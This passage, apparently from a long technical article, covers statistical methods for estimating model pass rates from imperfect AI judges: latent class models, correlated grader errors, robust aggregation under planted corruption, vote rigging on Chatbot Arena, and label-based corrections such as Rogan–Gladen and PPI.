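For step 3, suppose θ is 60% and three graders have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on correct and incorrect responses alike. The first and third pass a response, and the second fails it. The odds that it is correct are (0.6/0.4) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.7/0.3) = 7.9, so w is 0.89.

This amounts to a weighted vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a grader's weight as log[(sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity))]. The weight is positive if Youden's J is positive and negative if the grader is worse than chance, so a pass from a worse-than-chance grader counts as evidence against the response. A grader that passes everything has no influence, so the two such graders that moved the majority vote to 71% would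 not affect the result here.

The table shows the algorithm's progress on 1,000 responses judged by these three graders, using the verdict counts we expect on average. Each pair of figures gives sensitivity and specificity.

| | True value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 58.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Grader A | 90%, 90% | 90%, 87% | 89%, 86% | 89%, 86% |
| Grader B | 80%, 80% | 85%, 85% | 83%, 82% | 82%, 81% |
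| Grader C | 70%, 70% | 77%, 77% | 73%, 72% | 71%, 71% |

Round 1 overestimates the accuracy of the weaker graders because each of them helped decide the majority it is now compared with. Every figure reaches its true value only after many more rounds, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

Implementations differ in ways that affect the estimated pass rate. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts from random accuracies between 50% and 100% and leaves θ out of step 3, which amounts to assuming that half of the responses are correct. That may be good enough for labelling individual responses, but it is a poor assumption for estimating a pass rate. The algorithm can also stop at a local optimum, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes, so it makes sense to run it from several starting points.

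### Why it takes three graders

Two graders give us three measurements, which are each grader's pass rate and the share of responses that both pass. The model has five unknowns: θ, two sensitivities and two specificities. In the example, graders A and B agree in passing 44% of responses and in failing 30%, while A alone passes 14% and B alone passes 12%. These figures fit any true pass rate from 38% to 74%, and grading more responses wouldn't narrow that range. The true rate is 38% if neither grader ever fails a correct response, and 74% if neither ever passes an incorrect one.

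For example, *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* fitted such a model to two tests for wound infections, found that the answers depended on where the algorithm started, and used a model with three tests instead.

Three graders provide seven facts for seven unknowns, and Ameur and colleagues give a short proof that these are enough. Let c₁₂ be the share of responses that graders 1 and 2 both pass, minus the product of their pass rates. If errors are independent, the truth is the only thing that makes two graders agree more than chance would, so:

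c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

The same holds for the other two pairs. For all three graders, let T be the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their own averages. Then:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

Dividing T² by c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃ cancels every J and leaves r = (1 − 2θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)), so θ(1 − θ) = 1/(r + 4). In the example, the three pairwise figures are 0.1152, 0.0768 and 0.0576, and T is −0.0092. Then r is one sixth and θ(1 − θ) is 0.24, so θ is either 60% or 40%.

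A true rate of 40% with graders that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce exactly the same verdicts as a true rate of 60% with graders that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Choosing between the two requires assuming that graders are better than chance. It is enough to assume this about most of them, because graders that are worse than chance tend to disagree with the rest and can be identified from the verdicts. Starting the algorithm from the majority vote builds in this assumption.

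There are two ways to estimate the true pass rate, θ, with only two graders, and both need a further assumption. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a "one-coin" version of the model, in which each grader's sensitivity equals its specificity. This leaves three unknowns, so two graders can determine θ unless it is exactly 50%. A strict or lenient grader violates the assumption. Hui and Walter's method instead applies the same two graders to two groups with different true rates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes its use on 411 American criminal trials, with judge and jury as the graders, and burglary and car theft as the groups. The estimated probability that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. For AI evaluation,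 the groups could be two models, but the method would then assume that the graders have the same error rates on both.

Even when every assumption holds, estimating the pass rate from agreement is imprecise. For the three graders in the example and 1,000 responses, the large-sample standard error of θ is about 3.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for one perfect grader. About 170 trusted labels would also give a standard error of 3.7 points.

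### Five graders, three with the same errors

Now suppose that the graders' errors are not all independent. Five graders judge 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct. Three of the graders pass all the correct responses and the same 200 incorrect ones, so they share errors on 20% of responses. The other two each err independently on 10% of responses.

The bloc outvotes the honest graders every time, so the majority vote passes 800 responses, giving a pass rate of 80%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm doesn't correct this. It starts from the majority vote, which the three bloc members match perfectly, so it estimates their sensitivity and specificity at 100%. Their verdicts then determine every w, so the next round changes nothing and the algorithm stops at 80%.

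An honest grader passes 540 of the 600 correct responses and 20 of the 200 false passes, for a total of 560 of the 800 responses that the algorithm treats as correct. It fails 180 of the remaining 200. The algorithm therefore estimates its accuracy as (560 + 180)/1,000 = 74%.

| | True sensitivity, specificity | True accuracy | Estimated sensitivity, specificity | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
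| Each bloc member | 100%, 50% | 80% | 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Each honest grader | 90%, 90% | 90% | 70%, 90% | 74% |

The average error correlation is 0.3, because three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0. The effective number of graders is therefore 5/2.2, or about 2.3. Even so, the majority is wrong twice as often as a single honest grader.

The verdicts do contain signs that something is wrong. The fitted model predicts that the two honest graders will agree in failing 9% (0.3²) of the 800 responses that the bloc passes, but they agree in failing 21%. The three-grader formula also gives different pass rates depending on which three of the five graders it uses. It gives 80% for the seven trios with at least two bloc members and 60% for the three trios with one bloc member and both honest graders.

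Neither sign shows which answer is right. Suppose the true rate is 80%, the bloc is perfect, and the two other graders share a fault that makes each of them fail 90% of a particular set of 200 correct responses. On the other responses, they err independently 10% of the time, as before. The verdicts then have the same probabilities as in the original scenario, so no calculation on them can tell the two scenarios apart, however many responses there are.

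An evaluator who notices that three graders never disagree could keep only one of them and get the right answer of 60%. But three perfect graders would never disagree either, and adding a few random errors to each grader's verdicts could hide a bloc.

### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because many diseases have no definitive test (a "gold standard"). They call the Dawid–Skene approach latent class analysis. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derived explicit formulas for three tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. Independence is doubtful because mild cases are hard for all the tests to detect. Similarly, every grader could miss a subtle bug in a program.

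We can measure the method's error where a gold standard exists. Spencer reports data on 666 people who took three hearing tests. According to the gold standard, 42% had impaired hearing, but the model estimated 54%. The model also estimated the tests' false-positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, when the actual rates were 40%, 36% and 54%.

In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 graduates in three ways whether they had received poor or failing grades, and checked the answers against university records. For two of the questions, the model estimated that only 1% to 2% of those with such grades failed to report them, but the records showed that about 25% did. Presumably, people who forgot or concealed a grade did so however they were asked, so their answers agreed. Spencer explains that the model's estimates in effect rest on whatever version of the truth makes the tests look most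 accurate, so the error rates it estimates tend to be too low.

The natural remedy is to model the dependence, but Albert and Dodd (2004) found in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the medical counterpart of the true pass rate). With few tests, the usual checks of model fit may not distinguish the right model from a wrong one.

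Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, describe the two main rival models. One assumes that each patient has a hidden severity, drawn from a bell curve, that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on every test. The other assumes that some patients are such clear cases that every test gets them right, while the tests err independently on everyone else. Both are plausible for graders too, since responses could vary smoothly in how hard they are to judge or divide into obvious and difficult ones. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, such models give substantially different estimates. Most panels of AI judges have fewer than ten members, and according to the paper, with ten or fewer tests it is typically very difficult to tell statistically which model is right.

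Albert and Dodd advise reporting the range of estimates from several models. A range is better than a single estimate, but it can still exclude the true value. In simulations where some patients were clear cases, Erosheva and Joutard found that all four models they tried tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity in large samples.

### Models of dependence between AI judges

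Balasubramanian and colleagues show that assuming graders are independent can produce a badly wrong estimate, even when each grader's error rates are known exactly. In one example, graders 1 and 3 usually agree and grader 2 usually differs from them. Grader 1 fails a response while graders 2 and 3 pass it. Treating the graders as independent gives a 97% probability that the response is correct. The actual probability is 4%, because this unusual combination of verdicts is 25 times as likely for an incorrect response as for a correct one.

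They also proved that adding graders may not help. In their theorem, each grader is better than chance, but on a fixed share of the correct responses, most of the panel wrongly votes "fail" together. Combining the verdicts as if the graders were independent gets those responses wrong however large the panel is. A rule that accounts for the dependence between graders can detect these shared errors, and its error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. But that dependence is hard to learn from unlabelled verdicts, and Albert and Dodd's warning applies here.

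Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the shared causes directly, such as a common preference for long answers. For pass/fail verdicts, their method sorts the judges into three groups that are independent of one another once quality and the shared cause are taken into account. It then has to distinguish quality from bias among the hidden factors. By default, it identifies quality from the variation that the judges share most strongly. In the five-grader example, that variation is the bloc's verdict, so this rule would select the wrong factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the rule may fail.

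An evaluator who can't model the dependence may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. Given such a limit, Ameur and colleagues compute the range of true rates consistent with three judges' verdicts. In one simulation with a true rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, and allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit on dependence has to come from outside the data, as does the limit on ε for a single list of verdicts.

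### Dishonest majorities and a few trusted ratings

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, asked how well an evaluator can find the best share β of a set of items when most raters may be dishonest. Many raters each score a random selection of the items. A share α of the raters is reliable, meaning that they agree with the evaluator on average and make independent errors. The others can collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The evaluator also rates a few items personally, after everyone else has finished.

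Without those personal ratings, the task is impossible if α is below one half, just as it is when most runs are corrupted. The dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour but apply it to a shuffled list of items, giving a bad item the scores of a good one.

The personal ratings resolve this. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large cluster. There can be at most 1/α clusters of that size, or two if 40% of the raters are reliable. The evaluator can check each cluster against the personal ratings and keep the best match. Any two raters may have scored no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in the missing scores by looking for a table in which many rows are alike, which also smooths out individual errors.

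Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within ε of the best possible, where ε is a tolerance and not a contamination share. Up to constant factors, this guarantee requires 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) from the evaluator. When there are as many raters as items, neither requirement grows with the number of items.

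If 40% of raters are reliable, β is 60% and the tolerance is 0.1, the formulas give about 260,000 ratings per rater and 600 from the evaluator, ignoring the unknown constants. The first number is too large for the guarantee to be used with a panel of five graders and 1,000 responses. With 600 trusted labels on randomly chosen responses, the evaluator could already estimate the pass rate with a standard error of 2 points, without any other graders. The theorem is more useful for picking out good items from a huge collection than for estimating one rate. The evaluator also chooses the share β in advance, so finding the pass rate would take further ratings at different quality levels.

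The principle behind it does apply to small panels. In the five-grader example, the two explanations differ most on the 168 responses that the bloc passes and both honest graders fail. If the true rate is 60%, we should expect 162 of these to be incorrect, but if it is 80%, all of them are correct. Trusted labels for two or three of them would almost certainly show which explanation is right.

Such targeted labels work only if the evaluator has thought of the right explanations. Random labels don't depend on that, and fairly few may be enough. The US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises a follow-up by Albert and Dodd, who found that gold-standard results for a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit by people as the default, with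 the panel of judges as a secondary check. In their simulations, increasing the dependence between three judges raised the average error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 points. The average error stayed within 1 point when the estimate used human labels for a random 10% of responses.

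## Experiments that plant corrupted graders

In a real evaluation nobody knows which verdicts are wrong, so it's hard to tell whether a robust method has worked. Researchers can instead plant errors themselves and measure how far each estimate moves. They have done this with panels of AI judges, batches of simulated data and the votes behind a public ranking of AI models.

### A panel of judges with planted faults

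When several judges score a response, evaluators often report the average. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested whether the geometric median does better when some of the scores are corrupted. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Suppose three judges rate a response on two attributes. Two give (3, 3) and the third gives (0, 0). The mean is (2, 2), but the geometric median is (3, 3), because moving away from (3, 3) adds more distance to the two matching scores than it saves to the third.

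A program finds the geometric median by starting from the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average, weighting each judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate. In this example, the estimate moves from (2, 2) to (2.4, 2.4), then to (2.67, 2.67), and continues towards (3, 3).

The experiment used 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as judges, with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. They scored responses from three datasets:

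- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 responses, which trained people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes such as helpfulness and correctness.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 responses, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3 has 100 pairs of responses in several languages, with one number from −4 to 4 for how much better people found one response than the other.

Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges each and replaced individual scores at random, at rates of up to 50%. They compared the mean, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each attribute separately. They measured each method's typical error per response against the reference ratings, using the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors.

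| Planted scores | Fault they imitate | Geometric median compared with the mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | Software can't read the judge's reply | RMSE within 0.3 points at every rate | Close to the geometric median |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Hostile judge | RMSE within 0.3 points at every rate | Close to the geometric median |
| Top or bottom score on each attribute, at random | Judge confuses attributes | Better from 10% corruption upwards; 1.18 against about 1.45 at 30% | Worse than the geometric median |
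| Numbers far outside the scale | Software extracts a nonsensical number | Far better; 9.2 against about 4,951 at 40% | Close to the geometric median |

(The figures of 1.18 and 1.45 come from the second-smallest panel on HelpSteer 2. The other figures are for the largest panel, and the last pair is also from HelpSteer 2.)

The geometric median's measured gain for random top and bottom scores was about 19%, although Acharya and colleagues wrote in the abstract on the conference website that it gained one to three orders of magnitude on both of the last two kinds of corruption.

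The paper also compares small panels with a single large judge. When 30% of scores were replaced with random top or bottom scores, a panel of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total reached an RMSE of 1.18, while Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion, reached 1.55. Averaging the panel's scores gave about 1.45, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from using the geometric median and the rest from having three judges. However, this comparison was made under heavy planted corruption, and a single judge has no other scores to offset a bad one.

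The trimmed mean was tested only on simulated data. When 30% of the judges were corrupted, trimming half as much as needed left an error that adding judges did not remove, while the geometric median approached its predicted limit.

### What robustness costs when the scores are honest

Without planted corruption, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the median increase across panels and datasets was 0.9%. Increasing the number of judges to three reduced the error sharply, and adding a fourth made little difference.

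In a control experiment, Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with the reference ratings plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The mean now did slightly better than both medians, as theory predicts for errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. They conclude that the geometric median's advantage comes from protecting against biased scores, not imprecise ones.

The error of all three methods fell as more of these noisy scores replaced the judges' own, so the judges' real scores must have been further from the reference ratings than the noisy scores were. Robust aggregation leaves most of these ordinary errors in place.

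### Corrupted judges that agree with each other

Acharya and colleagues explain the small differences for zeros and mirror images by arguing that such scores leave the mean unchanged when they fall in the middle of the scale. That could apply to HelpSteer 3, where zero is the middle, but on HelpSteer 2 zero is the lowest possible score, so planted zeros pull the mean down.

A better explanation is that these planted scores agree with each other. Suppose honest judges are exactly right and every corrupted score for a response lands on the same wrong point, a distance D from the truth. If one of three judges is corrupted, the mean is off by D/3 and the geometric median is exact. If two are corrupted, the mean is off by 2D/3, but the geometric median is at the wrong point, so it is off by D.

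At a 10% corruption rate, at least two of the three scores are bad on only 2.8% of responses, and the geometric median's RMSE is 0.17D, against 0.20D for the mean. At a 30% rate, at least two are bad on 21.6% of responses, and the mean has the lower RMSE, at 0.40D against 0.46D for the geometric median. The two methods have equal RMSE at a corruption rate of one in six.

Two corrupted judges that give random top and bottom scores rarely agree on every attribute, so they usually pull in different directions and the geometric median moves only part of the way towards them. The coordinate-wise median does worse because it is wrong on every attribute where the two corrupted judges match, which is half of them on average. (The paper's motivating example for the geometric median doesn't show this difference. It has three good judges near (2.5, 2.5) and a corrupted one at (0, 5), and the coordinate-wise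 median would also stay near the good judges.) The geometric median therefore has its largest advantage when corrupted judges fail independently, and it can do worse than the mean when they fail in the same way.

### Can a bad judge bias a pass rate without limit?

*RoPoLL*'s central theoretical claim is that the mean has "unbounded bias" under any amount of corruption, however many judges there are. Acharya and colleagues prove it by moving one judge's corrupted scores further and further away. If one judge in three is corrupted 10% of the time, its corrupted scores must be 30 points too high to shift the average by 1 point (30 × 0.1/3 = 1), and 300 points too high to shift it by 10.

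A scale from 0 to 4 excludes such scores. If all scores stay on the scale, the bias of the mean is at most the corrupted share times the length of the scale. With 10% of all scores corrupted, that is at most 0.4 points on HelpSteer 2. For pass/fail verdicts it is at most 10 percentage points, which matches the earlier range of q ± ε.

Even the geometric median has a large error on out-of-scale numbers. Its RMSE of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the 0–4 scale, because at a 40% corruption rate the panel has at least two bad scores on 35% of responses. Clipping every score to the 0–4 range would keep any method's error at or below 4. The planted numbers were also far more extreme than the out-of-scale scores that judges produced on their own. The planted numbers were centered 10 points above the truth, whereas the judges' lowest score on HelpSteer 2 was −1.

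The guarantee for the geometric median also becomes simpler for pass rates. If at least a share 1 − α of the graders are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of it, however far off the other graders are. With one bad grader in three, the multiplier is 1.15. For pass/fail verdicts, a correct grader is at distance zero, so a panel of three reaches the correct verdict if two of its graders are correct. This is the same as a majority vote, because the geometric median of a list of zeros and ones is whichever value is more common.

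The full theorem for scores adds a probability that enough judges are close to the truth. For three judges, the probability that its formula guarantees is at most 31%, even with no corruption, so the case for panels of this size depends on the experiments.

A pass rate can be estimated by averaging the graders' verdicts or by taking the majority verdict on each response. The table gives the resulting pass rates when a model's true pass rate is 60% and three otherwise perfect graders have some of their verdicts replaced by passes.

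| Verdicts replaced by passes | Average, separate errors | Majority, separate errors | Either method, errors on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61.1% | 64.0% |
| 30% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The majority vote estimates the pass rate more accurately even at a 30% corruption rate, where its RMSE on individual responses is larger. Errors that vary from response to response average out over a long test, so the method with the lower RMSE per response does not always give the more accurate pass rate. Neither method helps when the graders share their errors.

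### Failures that nobody planted

Acharya and colleagues also counted natural failures, in which their software could not extract scores from a judge's reply and recorded zeros. Across the 13 judges, this happened for 0.6% of responses in HelpSteer 2, 3.4% in HelpSteer 3 and none in UltraFeedback.

The paper reports a rate of 33% on HelpSteer 3 for Gemma-4B, the smallest judge, but its own chart shows none of the 13 judges above 16%. The chart's values average 3.4%. Adding three Claude models that the researchers tested only on HelpSteer 3 raises the average to 6.0%, so the 33% apparently belongs to one of those models.

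An evaluator can usually see this kind of failure. UltraFeedback's scale starts at 1, for example, so zero isn't a possible score. The evaluator can run the judge again or leave the score out, as Acharya and colleagues do in their condition without planted errors. Robust aggregation is more useful for bad scores that look like ordinary ones.

### Simulated batches with an adversary

Jain and Orlitsky placed fewer restrictions on their planted errors. They simulated batches of data and let an adversary control up to 49% of them. They compared their batch-deleting method, described earlier, with a plain average of all the data and with an "oracle" that knows which batches are bad and ignores them. No real method can be expected to beat the oracle, so the gap between their method and the oracle measures how much accuracy is lost by not knowing which batches are bad.

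In the tests that varied the corrupted share or the number of batches, each batch held 1,000 samples, each in one of 200 categories. The error was the total difference between the estimated and true category shares, averaged over ten trials. With 40% of batches corrupted, the method's error was close to the oracle's and far lower than the plain average's. It grew roughly in proportion to the corrupted share and was still small when 49% of batches were corrupted.

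They tried corrupted batches at many distances from the truth and reported the distance that hurt their method most. Batches very far from the truth were easy to detect, and the method then did almost as well as the oracle. Batches very close to the truth did little harm even when they weren't removed. The most harmful batches were in between, as in the earlier example where a group controlling three runs has to choose between a large false score and a plausible one. Testing many distances makes the result stronger than testing a few fixed kinds of corruption would, although an adversary might find a strategy the simulations didn't include.

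The simulations also match the ε/√k theory. Longer batches reduced the method's error. More batches helped at first, but then the method's error levelled off while the oracle's error kept falling.

These results may not carry over to small evaluations. The test that went up to 49% corruption had 80,000 honest batches, while an evaluator may have only 20 runs. The researchers also used a small simulation to help choose the method's settings, which is harder when nobody knows what the corruption looks like.

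### Dishonest votes in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength score and predicts how often one model beats another from the difference in their scores. Anyone can vote, so a developer or a fan could submit dishonest votes that all favor one model.

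*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) estimated how many such votes it would take. The experiments used an offline copy of the ranking, so they did not affect the real one. The table gives some of the results for models in the top five.

| Model | Change in rank | Dishonest votes needed | As a share of the model's existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
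| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 0.8% |

Because the site chooses the models at random, the attacker would need many more conversations than votes. Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro to first place would have taken about 45,000 conversations, which would have given the site a chance to notice. The site already had protection against bots and limits on how fast one person could vote, and its developers were adding logins and further checks. At the time, they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

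*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Adding 20,000 dishonest votes, a little over 1% of the total, raised a model by about four places on average with a simple strategy and about ten with a more efficient one. In one case, a model rose 15 places after about 27,000 dishonest votes, but only one place after the same number of ordinary votes. A few hundred dishonest votes improved the rank of some models. Another 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by only about one place.

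The efficient strategy assumed that the attacker knew a lot about the site. In a smaller simulation of 25 models with more realistic limits, the average gain was three to five places.

Min and colleagues also tested defenses. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but an attacker could vary the votes to avoid this. Another defense discarded votes that contradicted a model's past record. Even at its strictest setting, the more efficient strategies still raised a model six or seven places.

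That filter can also remove valid votes, because strong models sometimes do lose to weak ones. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, moved GPT-4-0125-preview past GPT-4-1106-preview into first place on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. Nothing suggests that these votes were dishonest, but a filter for improbable results could easily discard them.

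Removing two random votes would almost certainly have changed nothing. These two mattered because the researchers searched for the most influential votes and the leading models were nearly tied. The same can happen with pass rates. If one model passes 620 of 1,000 tasks and another passes 619, changing two of the first model's passes to fails reverses their order, although its pass rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. So a method can estimate every model's score well and still give an unreliable ranking. The breakdown point doesn't measure how little corruption would reverse a close result.

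### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planting errors lets researchers measure exactly how much damage the errors do, and vary their number and kind while holding everything else fixed. In a full simulation such as Jain and Orlitsky's, the right answer is also known exactly. *RoPoLL* treats ratings from people or GPT-4 as the right answer, though these may be wrong.

The larger uncertainty is whether real errors resemble the planted ones. *RoPoLL* planted faults in each judge independently, but the judges' real successes and failures tended to coincide. If a rating counts as a success when it falls within a given distance of the reference rating, the correlation between judges' successes was about 0.45 to 0.53. By the formula for the effective number of graders, three such judges count as about 1.5 independent ones.

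Many of the real errors were also steady biases rather than occasional absurd scores. Acharya and colleagues report each judge's average error on UltraFeedback, where a robust method helps with some panels but not others. On truthfulness, the average errors of the largest panel's judges were −0.61, −0.01 and +0.05 points. If every score were off by its judge's average error, the panel's mean would be 0.19 points too low and its median only 0.01.

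The three judges on the panel that had outperformed Mistral-Large-3 rated honesty 0.47, 0.54 and 0.61 points higher than GPT-4 did, so both the panel's mean and its median would be 0.54 points above GPT-4's rating. Most other panels would have had a similar gap, because 12 of the 13 open-weight judges gave higher average honesty ratings than GPT-4 did. Either the judges were too lenient or GPT-4 was too strict, and the judges' scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

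## Tests of the corrections on human-labelled data

Four studies tested the corrections on mistakes that AI judges made by themselves, rather than on planted errors, whose realism depends on the researchers. The right answers came from people in three studies and from a benchmark's answer key in the fourth. The researchers used a random part of these answers as the labelled subset, corrected the judge's pass rate with it, and compared the result with the pass rate calculated from all the answers.

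The studies evaluate a confidence interval by its width and its coverage, which is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true rate.

### Win rates on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction, with an interval that accounts for sampling error in both the judge's pass rate and its estimated error rates. They first simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true pass rates, and the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

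The next test used votes from Chatbot Arena. A "pass" here means the visitor preferred the model's answer, so the true pass rate is the model's win rate. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 repetitions, a random 10% of the votes served as the labelled subset.

| Model | True win rate | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 21.0 points |
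| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 26.2 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 17.8 points |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 19.3 points |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 25.6 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 26.7 points |

The coverage is as good as promised, but the intervals are too wide to separate neighbours such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1.

The correction can make a ranking better or worse, depending on the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never put the six models in the right order, while the corrected rates did so in 37% of repetitions. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts gave the right order 86% of the time and the corrected rates only 46%. GPT-4.1's bias hardly affected the order, so correcting it mostly added noise from the estimated error rates. When Lee and colleagues raised the labelled share to 40%, the corrected rates gave the right order 75% of the time, compared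 with 61% for the raw verdicts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared all the main corrections on newer votes from the same website. They used three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons each, one for each opponent of Claude Opus 4. Its true win rate was 52.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% against Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. A random 10% of the votes in each set, about 41 to 49, formed the labelled subset. The table covers 1,000 random splits for each combination of judge and opponent.

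| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | Too narrow to be valid |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++, influence-function estimator, maximum likelihood | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

Coverage of the raw verdicts fell to 0% in three of the six combinations: GPT-4o-mini on the comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges on those with Qwen3-235B. Coverage was nearly perfect for GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro comparisons because its wrongful passes and failures happened to cancel out. An evaluator without labels couldn't have known whether the errors cancelled out.

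The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. The correction divides by J, so a small J widens the intervals, and the judges' estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues also produced wide Rogan–Gladen intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 labels among 2,000 responses, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also considerably biased. However, none of the simulated judges had a J above 0.6, and the gap between the methods narrows as judges improve.

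### The corrections against the labels alone

Chen, Lu and colleagues didn't compare the corrections with the simplest alternative, ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. For a win rate near 50%, a standard 90% interval from 49 labels is 2 × 1.645 × 0.5/√49, or about 23 points wide. From 41 labels it is about 26 points wide. Both are narrower than the 27 to 30 points of the best corrections, so the two judges seem to have added no precision. One reason may be that PPI++ had to estimate its weight from fewer than 50 labels.

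Lee and colleagues did make this comparison for Rogan–Gladen. They estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B. Even with unlimited judged responses, no judge was accurate enough for the corrected rate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences. Whether a judge is accurate enough therefore depends partly on the task.

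### Moving error rates to a new test set

Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen, unlike the other corrections, lets an evaluator measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them on later test sets. In their simulation, the judge has a fixed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, and the model gets half of the test set right. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased as the share of correct responses in the labelled subset varies from 25% to 75%.

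The other methods become biased, as in the earlier example with oversampled incorrect responses. If only 25% of the labelled responses are correct, PPI estimates a pass rate of 40% instead of 50%, the verdict-based estimator gives 32%, and the labels alone give 25%.

This argument assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in response length, response style or prompt type could make this assumption false. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses. Their Chatbot Arena experiment doesn't test the assumption, because both sets came from the same pool of votes.

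Fiedler's data do test it. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions in each subject, from 239 in biology to 430 in mathematics, formed the labelled subset. The table shows Mistral Large's error rates on Qwen's answers.

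| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.7% | 56.9% | 0.52 |
| Engineering | 65.0% | 79.6% | 0.45 |
| Biology | 98.8% | 39.5% | 0.38 |
| Law | 84.2% | 34.2% | 0.18 |

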